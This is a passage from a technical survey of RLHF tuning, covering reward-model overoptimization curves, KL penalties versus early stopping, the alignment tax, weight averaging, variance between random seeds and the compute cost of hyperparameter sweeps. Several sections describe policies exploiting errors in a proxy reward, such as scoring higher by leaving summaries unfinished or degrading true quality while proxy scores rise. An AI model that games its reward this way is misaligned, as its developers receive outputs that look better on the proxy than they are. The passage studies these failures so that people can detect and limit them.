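where $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but β here is always the KL coefficient.) The best-of-n curve has the stronger support. They chose it using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still fit at $n=60{,}000$. The RL curve has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't be right very early in training.

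### What the curve implies for the length of a run

The RL curve peaks where $\log d=a/b-1$. A run that reaches $k$ times the peak's $d$ keeps a fraction $k(1-\log k)$ of the peak gain, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ was roughly proportional to the number of steps. In that case, $k$ is also roughly the ratio of the run's steps to the steps needed to reach the peak.

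| Steps, relative to the best stopping point | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.4 | 2 | 92% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0% |

Training for twice the optimal time reduces quality more than twice as much as training for half the optimal time, so a developer who is unsure when quality peaks is better off stopping early.

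The location of the peak depends strongly on the reward model. In the RL fits, $a$ was the same for every proxy size and $b$ fell as the proxy grew. If $a/b$ is 3, the peak is at about 55 nats, and reducing $b$ by 14% moves it to about 148 nats. A KL target from another project is therefore a poor guide. Policy size mattered much less. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger one gained less.

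The same curve fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

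### KL penalty or early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At the same KL divergence from the initial policy, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no measurable advantage in gold score. The penalty therefore affected true quality much as early stopping would, and they set it to zero in all their other experiments.

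This result can be reconciled with InstructGPT's, in which human raters disliked models trained with β = 0. If those runs were all equally long, the ones without a penalty probably went past the peak. A large enough penalty also has a practical advantage over early stopping, because the KL divergence levels off and the choice of stopping point matters less.

Some later experiments suggest that the penalty can do more than early stopping. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tuned PPO on a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before reaching the reward achieved at 0.05, and it began refusing to answer or leaving sentences unfinished. They saw this across more than 20 runs. Stopping those runs earlier would have avoided the collapse but not given the higher reward. However,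 the reward here is the proxy's own score, so the result does not show that a penalty improves true quality at a given KL divergence.

Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. With a KL penalty, the resulting policies beat the supervised model in 56% of simulated comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on a dialogue dataset. Without the penalty, they won 53% and 51%. On a set of technical questions, the penalty made almost no difference (59% against 58%). Singhal and colleagues hypothesize that the penalty discourages repetitive text, which would be unlikely under the starting model. They did not compare the policies at equal KL divergence, so early stopping might have produced some of the same benefit.

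Gao and colleagues warn that their finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they used mostly default PPO settings. Most likely, a penalty does not improve quality at a given KL divergence when PPO is already stable, but it can keep a less stable run from collapsing before it reaches peak quality. Plotting an independent measure of quality against KL divergence for several values of β, at more than one learning rate, would test this directly.

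The clip range may matter too, because limiting each update also slows the drift from the starting model. Gao and colleagues observed less overoptimization with this indirect limit than with an explicit KL penalty, but do not know why.

### Entropy bonuses

In Çağatan and Akgün's summarization experiments, runs with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty overoptimized at a learning rate where the penalty kept training stable. With the penalty, the KL divergence of their 6.9-billion-parameter model also stayed small.

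Policy entropy was still a useful warning sign. The entropy bonus shrank during training in stable runs and grew in overoptimized runs. With verifiable rewards, the usual worry is that entropy falls too fast, so developers can't interpret a change in entropy the same way in both settings.

The comparison between the two terms is not quite even, because Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy term, but not the KL penalty, by response length. They did this to keep the policy from earning the bonus by writing longer responses, which have more total entropy. For a 50-token summary, the same coefficient is therefore fifty times weaker in the entropy term. They also limited the study to one dataset because they could not reproduce baseline results on Anthropic's preference data.

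### How much drift the preference data supports

A reward model trained on more human feedback should be safe to optimize for longer. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, which corresponds to a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data did not help. The loss with 2,000 comparisons was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but they could not find a simple formula for the effect.

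Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the policy may drift by at most $K$ nats, and $M$ is the number of comparisons. The gain in true reward is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

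One half of the bound holds because raising the mean of a bell curve by $\Delta$ requires a KL divergence of at least $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, so a limit of $K$ nats allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other half, the data limit, depends on how many responses the labels cover. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The best of $n$ draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, so the labels support a gain of at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$.

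Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise the limit and only gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. Each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies only about 2.3 more nats of drift.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward and fit better than the alternatives they tried. They used best-of-n and a similar reweighting method instead of PPO. Gao and colleagues found that RL needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, probably because some of RL's drift is unrelated to reward. The slow growth may carry over to PPO, but the 2.3 nats figure probably does not.

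### The alignment tax and the pretraining mix

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that their RLHF models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. These included SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage, HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and translation from French to English. They added a third term to the training objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

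The last term rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and γ is its weight.

Tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model compared this term with a stronger KL penalty. Raising β a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2.0, did not restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP. Setting γ to 20 or more restored them but reduced reward somewhat, and the final models used 27.8. Training for 512,000 episodes instead of the usual 256,000 also lowered the benchmark scores.

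The paper's results fit a simple explanation of why β was the wrong setting to adjust. The KL penalty compares the policy with the supervised model only on the policy's own responses to the training prompts. Those prompts came from customers, who mostly wanted generated text and brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for classification or question answering. Because the weights are shared, an update can damage the model's ability to read a DROP passage without changing its answers to customers much, so the penalty does not reflect the damage. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of inputs. The KL penalty also cannot restore anything lost in supervised fine-tuning, because it uses the supervised model as its reference. The InstructGPT team mixed 10% pretraining data into supervised fine-tuning as well.

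The pretraining mix had little effect on labelers' overall ratings of the responses. On prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, though, the larger models trained with the mix did slightly worse than those trained without it. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the mix was the only one that did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. The mix also adds computation and requires access to the pretraining data.

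### Averaging the trained model with its starting point

Weight averaging needs neither extra training nor pretraining data. After RLHF, the developer mixes the trained weights $\theta$ with the supervised weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-w)\,\theta_0+w\,\theta$$

Lin and colleagues compared this with other ways of reducing the alignment tax. Their main experiments used rejection sampling, a simpler alternative to PPO that repeatedly fine-tunes the policy on the best of 32 responses to each prompt. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores declined steadily, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

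The alternatives to averaging included stopping after 2, 4, 6 or 8 of the 10 rounds, penalties on the change in weights, LoRA and distillation from the starting model. Each preserved some ability but gave up some reward, and averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them. In a separate comparison with PPO, raising the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.1 and 0.2 reduced the loss of abilities, but averaging did much better.

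Replaying pretraining data beat averaging on reading comprehension, but not on common sense or translation. This agrees with InstructGPT's success on SQuAD and DROP, but suggests that those two benchmarks may overstate how well mixing in pretraining data works. Lin and colleagues replayed up to about 1.6 billion tokens, four times as much text as the alignment data contained. This was roughly 0.1% of the model's pretraining data, so the sample may have barely represented some abilities.

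Averaging is also convenient for tuning, because trying another value of $w$ requires only an evaluation, while trying another β requires a new run. One trained model therefore gives a whole curve of trade-offs. Lin and colleagues recommend $w=0.2$ and report that it reduces the tax without hurting reward. By the formula above, this keeps only a fifth of the change RLHF made, so it would be surprising if reward did not fall. Before using 0.2, it would help to check which of the two models it multiplies and to evaluate several other values.

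They also tried different ratios for the lower, middle and upper layers. With an average ratio of 0.2, this version raised the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading-comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the change in win rate is about ten prompts and could be due to chance. Zephyr was trained with DPO, and there is less evidence for PPO.

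InstructGPT used a moving average of the policy's weights, which is easy to confuse with this method. With a decay rate of 0.992, it averages over roughly the last 125 updates. That smooths out noise late in training but gives the starting model almost no weight.

### Why the reward model's score is a bad selector

The reward model's average score can be a misleading way to choose the best run from a sweep, though it is the easiest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that optimizing against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, whether or not true quality improves.

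Gao and colleagues' curves show how large the error can be. At high KL divergence, the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to $d$. If three runs in a sweep end at a quarter of the best KL divergence, at the best, and at four times the best, their proxy gains are about 0.5, 1 and 2 times the middle run's. Selecting on the proxy picks the third run, which keeps only 61% of the achievable gold gain. A sweep of β has the same flaw. A smaller β allows a higher reward, as Lin and colleagues saw between 0.3 and 0.05, so the selected value will tend to be the weakest penalty that does not make the run collapse.

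Part of the problem is noise in the proxy score. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 1 point above average on the proxy is then expected to be only half a point above average in true quality. This kind of noise exaggerates differences between responses but leaves their ranking right on average, so it doesn't explain why gold scores decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

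A reward model can be reasonably reliable for evaluating models that were not trained against it. Ouyang and colleagues chose their supervised models by reward-model score because it predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. For the PPO policies, they chose settings such as β using human ratings, which is the best option when the budget allows.

A cheaper judge has to be independent of the reward used in training. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons probably shares many of the first one's errors. A large language model is more independent, but it may also prefer longer responses. In Singhal et al.'s tests, PPO with a length-only reward beat the supervised model about as often as PPO with a learned reward did (56% against 58% on WebGPT). On technical questions, taking the longest of eight responses from the supervised model won 57% of comparisons. Win rates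 are therefore easier to trust when the responses have similar lengths.

Detecting lost abilities requires separate tests, run on the starting model and on each candidate. Reading comprehension and translation are good choices because scores on both fell from early in training in Lin and colleagues' runs. Commonsense tests alone would have made the early checkpoints look better overall than the starting model.

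When independent judgments are too close to tell several runs apart, the run with the lowest KL divergence is preferable. On Gao and colleagues' curve, stopping at half the KL divergence that maximizes the gain gives up only about 5% of that gain, and the alignment tax is usually smaller there.

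## Differences between identical runs

Two runs with the same settings can end with different scores. Many published sweeps use only one run per hyperparameter value, so how much they show depends on how much repeated runs usually differ.

Reinforcement learning runs that differed only in their random seed gave different results even before anyone applied the method to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot ten times with the same algorithm and configuration, changing only the seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

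### Where the differences come from

| Source of chance | What differs between runs | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled responses | The tokens that the policy draws during training | Change only the sampling seed |
| Prompt order | Which prompts share a batch, and when they appear | Change only the shuffling seed |
| Earlier stages | The supervised model and the reward model | Start every run from the same two models |
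| Hardware | Rounding, and the timing of parallel work | Repeat a run with the same seed |
| Final evaluation | The responses sampled for the test | Test one checkpoint several times |

Small differences grow during training. One changed token can lead to a different answer, a different reward and a slightly different update, and the changed policy then generates the next batch.

Prompt order matters even in a run that goes through its data many times. Huang and colleagues drew a million prompts from a set of 116,722, so each prompt came up eight or nine times, and they reshuffled the set after every pass. Two runs with different seeds therefore see the same prompts but grouped into different batches.

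Fixing every seed doesn't guarantee an identical run. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and GPUs don't always add in the same order. The effect is usually tiny. Huang and colleagues found that padding prompts on the left instead of the right, which should make no difference, changed the average score of their largest reward model by about 0.0005. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference that small can change which one the policy picks. When a system samples and trains at the same time, which responses reach the optimizer first may also depend on which machine finished first.

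Developers can remove some sources of randomness. Huang and colleagues turned off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same token gets a different probability each time the program computes it, so importance ratios differ from 1 before the policy has changed.

### Four seeds of the summarization runs

Huang and colleagues trained the supervised model, the reward model and the PPO policy with four seeds at each of three sizes. Differences between the reward models therefore probably account for some of the spread between the PPO runs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the four reward models of each size.

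| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | 62.8% ± 0.2 | 66.9% ± 0.3 | 68.9% ± 0.4 |
| Average score | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 0.9 ± 2.4 | 4.8 ± 1.5 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 1.66 ± 0.09 | 1.36 ± 0.21 | 1.91 ± 0.08 |

The reward model's accuracy barely changed with the seed, but the scale of its scores varied, and the effect of PPO's settings depends on that scale. At 2.8 billion parameters and β = 0.05, a reward gain of one standard deviation of the scores offsets about 23 nats of drift if the spread of scores is one standard deviation below the average across seeds, and about 31 nats if it is one above. The same β therefore allows about a third more drift with some seeds than with others.

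A reward model's average score matters because unfinished summaries receive a fixed score of −1. A 2.8B reward model whose average is one standard deviation below the mean across seeds gives a typical response about −1.5, so a policy could score higher by leaving its summaries unfinished. Huang and colleagues shift each reward model so that the human-written summaries average zero, which may remove part of this difference between seeds.

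GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from the two 1B runs that drifted about 50 and 85 nats to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9B model. Yet these two runs had higher training reward than the other 1B runs, even after subtracting the KL penalty, so choosing the best 1B seed by training reward would have selected one of them.

How far a 1B run drifts seems to be random, but the drift probably did so much damage because the reward model was weak. GPT-3.5 agreed with the 1B reward models on only about 40% of comparisons, which is below chance, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger sizes. This low agreement also makes GPT-3.5 a harsh judge of any policy trained on a 1B reward model, but the failures were real, as the summaries without spaces show.

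Two failures in four runs are compatible with a true failure rate between about 7% and 93%. Four runs without a failure, as at each of the larger sizes, are still compatible with a rate of up to 53%. These runs alone therefore do not show that the larger models are less likely to fail with these settings, although the better reward models make that likely.

An average over seeds is a poor summary when some runs collapse and others do not, because no run scores near it. It is more useful to report the number of collapsed runs and the median of all runs. Rare collapses are also easy to miss. If one run in five collapses, three seeds will include no collapse about half the time, and it takes 14 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

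### Reasoning and code runs from 2026

Most recent multi-seed results come from GRPO-style training with verifiable rewards, usually with three seeds. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (*Correctness vs Efficiency*, 2026) trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. They varied how strictly the reward tested a program's speed, and repeated three of the reward versions with three seeds each. Cao, Wen and Chen (*When Correct Solutions Repeat*, 2026) compared GRPO with a variant that gives more credit to rare kinds of correct solution, using a 7-billion-parameter math model trained with LoRA and tested on 90 AIME problems. Fu, Lin and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diversity*, 2026) tested a bonus for spreading probability over correct answers.

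| Runs | Measure | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 7B | Share of programs that pass | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 32B | Share of programs that pass | 0.5 or less |
| Cao and colleagues, plain GRPO, 7B | Chance of solving a problem at least once, averaged over budgets of 1 to 256 attempts | 1.2 |
| Cao and colleagues, new method, 7B | Same | 2.2 |
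| Fu and colleagues, 1.5B and 7B | Gain over GRPO, averaged over six math benchmarks | 0.2 and 0.3 |

The last three rows are calculated from the papers' per-seed scores. Fu and colleagues' values describe the difference between two runs with the same seed, so they are not directly comparable with the rest. They are also small, because averaging over six benchmarks and 32 attempts per problem removes much of the evaluation noise.

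Zheng and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more sensitive to initialization, which would explain the larger spread at 7B. The evidence for this is weak. If the true standard deviation is 1 point, an estimate from three seeds can fall anywhere between about 0.2 and 1.9. Pooling the three reward versions helps, but the ratio of the two models' standard deviations is about 2, and it would have to reach about 2.4 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The two models also come from different families.

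Rates of particular kinds of failure can vary more between seeds than the overall score does. On the hard problems, the 32B model trained with the strictest reward gave wrong results 49.0% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. With a reward that tested only small inputs, it did so 37.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Its programs were too slow or used too much memory 8.7% of the time with the strictest reward and 17.3% with the small-input reward. These gaps are several times the seed spread, so three seeds were enough to show that the reward changed how programs fail.

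The two rewards gave pass rates of 61.6% and 61.7%. (According to the plot's caption, these are for the hard problems, but they probably cover the whole benchmark, because the two kinds of failure add up to 55% or more on the hard ones.) Three seeds are only enough to establish that the pass rates are within about a point of each other. Confirming or ruling out a true difference of 0.1 points would take hundreds of runs.

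### Noise in the final evaluation

Part of the spread between seeds has nothing to do with training. Suppose a benchmark has $N$ problems, the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the evaluation allows $k$ attempts at each. The variance of the score is

$$\frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{Nk}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{N}$$

where the bar means an average over problems. The first term comes from sampling the responses, and more attempts reduce it. The second comes from the choice of problems. It matters when someone generalizes to other problems, and it largely cancels when two similar models take the same test.

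On AIME 2024, random variation in the model's sampled answers alone gives scores a standard deviation of up to 9 points with one attempt at each problem, and up to 1.6 points with the 32 attempts that *DAPO* used. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) found that scores on such math benchmarks depend heavily on random seeds, decoding settings, prompt format and even the hardware and software used for testing.

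By a similar calculation, evaluation noise may explain most of the seed spread in how often the code study's programs were too slow. The study has 123 hard problems, with ten attempts at each. Sampling the test responses would produce a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points for a failure rate of 8.7% and up to 1.1 points for 17.3%, close to the reported 0.9 and 1.3. The training runs probably did differ in how often their programs gave wrong results, because that spread is 3.3 points, more than twice what sampling could produce.

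Greedy decoding removes the sampling noise, so the same checkpoint gets nearly the same score on each test, but it does not reduce differences between training runs. *WinDOM* (Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a 2-billion-parameter model that clicks on screen elements.

The clearest figures on evaluation noise for agents come from supervised fine-tuning, so they are not evidence about the stability of reinforcement learning. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on many different sets of 10,000 examples and ran each test task three times. The standard errors were mostly between 1 and 2 points per benchmark. They appear to include only the variation from repeating the same tasks, not the variation from the choice of tasks. For example, the reported standard error for a score of 20.7% is 1.6 points,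 but it would be 2.3 if the score came from 300 independent attempts.

Two of Raoof and colleagues' recipes appear to be the same. One experiment trained a model on 10,000 tasks from SWE-Smith, a collection of synthetic bug-fixing tasks, and that source ranked first. A later experiment on mixing the best sources included a recipe that used only the top one. The two models averaged 18.8% and 16.7% over three benchmarks. The gap is about 1.8 standard errors, so evaluation noise could explain most of it. Mixing the top four sources scored 18.2%, which is between the scores of the two apparent repeats.

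### How many seeds a comparison needs

Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds and δ the true difference between two settings. With $n$ runs of each setting, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. At the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations. For an 80% chance of that, the true difference has to be another 0.84 higher, so

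$$\delta=2.80\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n\approx15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

| Standard deviation between seeds | To detect 0.5 points | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 63 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 251 | 63 | 16 |

The table gives the number of runs per setting. The formula assumes that σ is known, but in practice σ has to be estimated, which can't be done from a single run and adds one or two runs. The smallest entries in the table are therefore too low.

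With three seeds and σ = 1, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 2.3 points, and the true figure is somewhat higher. Many differences that matter in tuning are smaller. Li Chen and colleagues compared two ways of preparing their model for GRPO, one with a larger teacher model and one without, and got 66.3% and 65.2% on benchmarks unlike the training data. If σ is 1 point for their runs, as it was for the 7B code runs, telling the two methods apart would take about 13 runs of each.

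In the screenshot study by Kang and colleagues, two nearly identical runs scored 7.2 points apart. This single pair gives a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, about 5 points. If that is right, it would take more than 30 runs per group size to test whether the 3.5-point drop from groups of six to groups of eight was real.

Pairing the runs can reduce the number. If both settings use the same seeds, and so perhaps the same prompt order and the same starting models, some of the luck affects both equally. Cao and colleagues' three seeds gave these scores:

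| Seed | GRPO | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 37.58 | 39.48 | 1.90 |
| 42 | 39.89 | 42.75 | 2.86 |
| 123 | 38.03 | 38.66 | 0.63 |

Seeds that were good for one method were also good for the other, so pairing the runs by seed reduces the standard error of the average 1.8-point gain from 1.44 to 0.65. Even so, the 95% interval from a paired t-test runs from −1.0 to 4.6. Cao and colleagues' main results use seed 42, which was the best of the three for both methods and gave a gain about 60% larger than the three-seed average.

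Fu and colleagues' gains were much steadier, at 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 with 7 billion. Both results would be significant under a paired t-test, but with three seeds that test relies heavily on the assumption that gains are normally distributed. A two-sided sign test, which uses only whether each gain is positive or negative, can't give a p-value below 0.25 with three seeds and needs six to get below 0.05. Fu and colleagues claim repeatability but not strong significance across seeds, which seems about right.

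### The best of many settings

Testing more settings makes the winner look better even when the settings don't matter. If 16 settings are equally good and each gets one run, the highest score is on average 1.77σ above their common mean. The gap is 0.85σ for three settings, 1.35σ for seven and 2.34σ for 64.

Cao and colleagues tested three values of their method's main setting, an exponent that controls how strongly it favors rare solutions, and the differences they found may be noise between seeds. Exponents of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 scored 35.96, 36.19 and 35.28 over budgets of up to 128 attempts, and they conclude that moderate strength works best. The best score is 0.4 points above the average of the three. Seeds of the 0.8 version have a standard deviation of about 1.6 on the same measure, so the best of three equally good exponents would typically score 1.3 points above their average. The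 plain GRPO baseline also varied between experiments, scoring 32.64 in this one and 33.90 to 34.99 across three seeds in the main comparison, though Cao and colleagues sensibly ask readers not to compare scores between the two.

The usual remedy is to rerun the few best settings with new seeds and judge them only on the new runs, because including the original scores would favor settings that had lucky first runs. For example, the borderline winner in Gan and colleagues' grid for web agents barely beat the supervised model when averaged over six seeds.

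Researchers who cannot rerun a setting can shrink its apparent gain to account for seed noise. If true quality varies across the sweep's settings with standard deviation $s$, and results vary across seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, a setting's expected true advantage over the sweep's average is $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$ times its observed advantage. When $s=\sigma$, the expected true advantage is half the observed one.

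### Bootstrapping over seeds

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without assuming a bell curve. Applied to seeds, it works as follows:

1. For each setting, collect the final scores of its $n$ runs.
2. Draw $n$ scores from that list at random, allowing repeats.
3. Recompute the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two settings.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

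Resampling can also be used for quantities more complicated than a difference. One can pick the best learning rate in each resampled sweep and count how often each value is chosen, or refit a curve of best setting against model size each time. If three neighboring values are each chosen about a third of the time, the sweep has not identified a best one.

Bootstrapping can't make up for too few seeds. Cao and colleagues' three paired gains can be resampled in only 27 ways, and the lowest and highest possible averages each come up 3.7% of the time. That is more than the 2.5% a 95% interval cuts from each end, so the interval is just the range of the data, 0.63 to 2.86. It excludes zero only because all three gains happened to be positive, while zero is well inside the t-test's interval. Ten seeds per setting would make the bootstrap much more reliable.

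What a confidence interval measures also depends on what is resampled. Cao and colleagues report a 95% bootstrap interval of 1.14 to 4.09 extra correct answers per problem, out of 256 attempts. They resample problems, not seeds, and use one trained model per method, so the interval supports the claim that these two models differ on problems like these. Evidence on whether the method would beat GRPO again after retraining has to come from the three seeds. Fu and colleagues treat variation across problems and variation across training runs separately, using a bootstrap over 441 problems for the variety of solutions and a comparison of paired training runs.

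### Measuring sensitivity across tasks

Seed noise also distorts measures of how sensitive a method is to its settings. If $S(e,h)$ is the normalized score of configuration $h$ on task $e$, averaged over seeds, and there are $T$ tasks, the metric of Adkins, Bowling and White for the gain from tuning each task separately is

$$\Phi=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{e}\max_h S(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac{1}{T}\sum_e S(e,h)$$

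Suppose someone tries three values of β on a summarization task and a dialogue task.

| β | Summarization | Dialogue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

Tuning β for each task gives an average score of (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The best single value, β = 0.05, gives 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.15. A method that scores 0.5 with every β on both tasks has a sensitivity of zero but is still the worse choice, so the metric is only useful alongside the scores.

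Noise inflates the metric because the first term takes the best of many noisy scores on every task, while the second averages over the T tasks before taking the best. If 16 configurations are equally good and each score has noise σ, the first term is too high by 1.77σ and the second by only $1.77\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. With four tasks, an insensitive method would appear to have a sensitivity of about 0.88σ. Averaging each score over ten seeds reduces that to 0.28σ. A cleaner fix is to choose the configurations using half of the seeds and compute both terms from the other half, which removes the bias toward lucky runs but leaves fewer seeds for each step.

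## What a sweep costs and how to make it cheaper

Repeating every setting with several seeds multiplies the compute a sweep needs, which is already high because each run has to generate its own training data.

### What one iteration costs

The compute an iteration takes depends on which models it runs and how often. One unit of compute here is a forward pass, in which a model processes one finished response. Training once on a response also requires a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, so it takes about three units in total. The table lists the units per response when all the models are the same size.

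| Work | PPO with a reward model, four passes | GRPO with an answer checker, β = 0, one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the response | 1 | 1 |
| Scoring it with the reward model | 1 | 0 |
| Reference model's probabilities | 1 | 0 |
| Value model's predictions | 1 | 0 |
| Updating the policy | 12 | 3 |
| Updating the value model | 12 | 0 |

Generating responses takes much longer than one would expect from this count, because the policy produces one token at a time and each token needs a separate forward pass through the model. The other steps process all the tokens of a response at once, which GPUs do far more efficiently.

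Khatri and colleagues used 64 GPUs for writing and 16 for updating, in runs that resemble the right-hand column. If both groups were equally busy, writing took four times as much GPU time as updating with a third of the arithmetic, so it took about 12 times as long per unit of arithmetic as other work. With that factor, writing takes 80% of the GPU time in the right-hand column but only about 31% in the left-hand one, where updates take 62% and the reward and reference models take less than 3% each. These shares are rough estimates from one hardware allocation, not timings, and slower sampling software would raise the share for writing.

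Settings therefore differ in the compute they use as well as in their results. In the left-hand column, halving the number of passes saves about 31% of the compute, while dropping the KL penalty saves less than 3%. Singhal and colleagues note that the cap on response length strongly affects training speed. Comparing settings after the same number of steps favors those that use more compute per step, so it is fairer to compare them after the same number of GPU-hours.

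### Why the runs can't share rollouts

The runs in a sweep can share their prompts, supervised model, reward model and reference model. They can also share the first batch of rollouts if they sample in the same way, since every policy starts identical. After the first update the policies differ, so each run has to generate its own responses.

Importance ratios could in principle correct for the difference, but if two policies have drifted 10 nats apart, a typical response from one is about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times less likely under the other. Reweighting one run's rollouts for the other would then give most of them almost no weight, and the result would depend on the few responses that are likely under both policies.

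DPO avoids this problem because it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. Every run in the sweep reads the same pairs, and the developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them. Singhal and colleagues' training times can be used to roughly estimate the saving. Their reward model for a dialogue dataset of 40,000 pairs took about 6 GPU-hours to train, and a DPO run makes similar passes over the same kind of data. If it takes about as long, 48 DPO runs would take around 290 GPU-hours, about a fifth as many as the PPO sweep below. Online versions of DPO lose this advantage because they collect new preferences from the policy during training.

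### A worked budget

Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO and LoRA on two GPUs. A run of 200 steps with 64 responses per step took about 16 hours, or 32 GPU-hours. A grid of four learning rates and four values of β, with three seeds per setting, would take 48 runs and 1,536 GPU-hours. That is more than five days on all 12 of their GPUs.

Other costs are smaller but not negligible:

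- Training a reward model took up to 12 GPU-hours per dataset. A sweep needs only one, unless each seed is to include the earlier stages.
- Comparing 100 responses with those of another model cost about \$3.50 in API fees. At 500 responses per run, judging all 48 runs would cost about \$840.
- Repeating the sweep on all three of their datasets would triple the bill, to 4,608 GPU-hours.

Singhal and colleagues found that the KL coefficient and the batch size mattered most for stable convergence. This suggests saving compute by sweeping only those two settings and keeping the learning rate at a value that already works.

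A grid search takes too much compute for the largest runs. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained mainly on verifiable rewards, at 100,000 H800 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Forty-eight such runs would take 4.8 million GPU-hours, about 1.8 times as much as pretraining the model. Even at 16,000 GPU-hours per run, the compute each of their mid-sized experiments used, 48 runs would take 768,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for their study.

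This arithmetic explains why OpenAI tried only two learning rates on the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, and why so many papers tune on one model or task and reuse the result.

### Stopping weak runs early

The simplest way to save compute is to start many runs and continue only the promising ones. Suppose a developer trains 16 settings for a quarter of the planned length and finishes only the best four. The first stage uses as much compute as four full runs and the second as much as three, so the total is 7 full runs instead of 16. For one seed in Singhal and colleagues' setup, that is 224 GPU-hours instead of 512.

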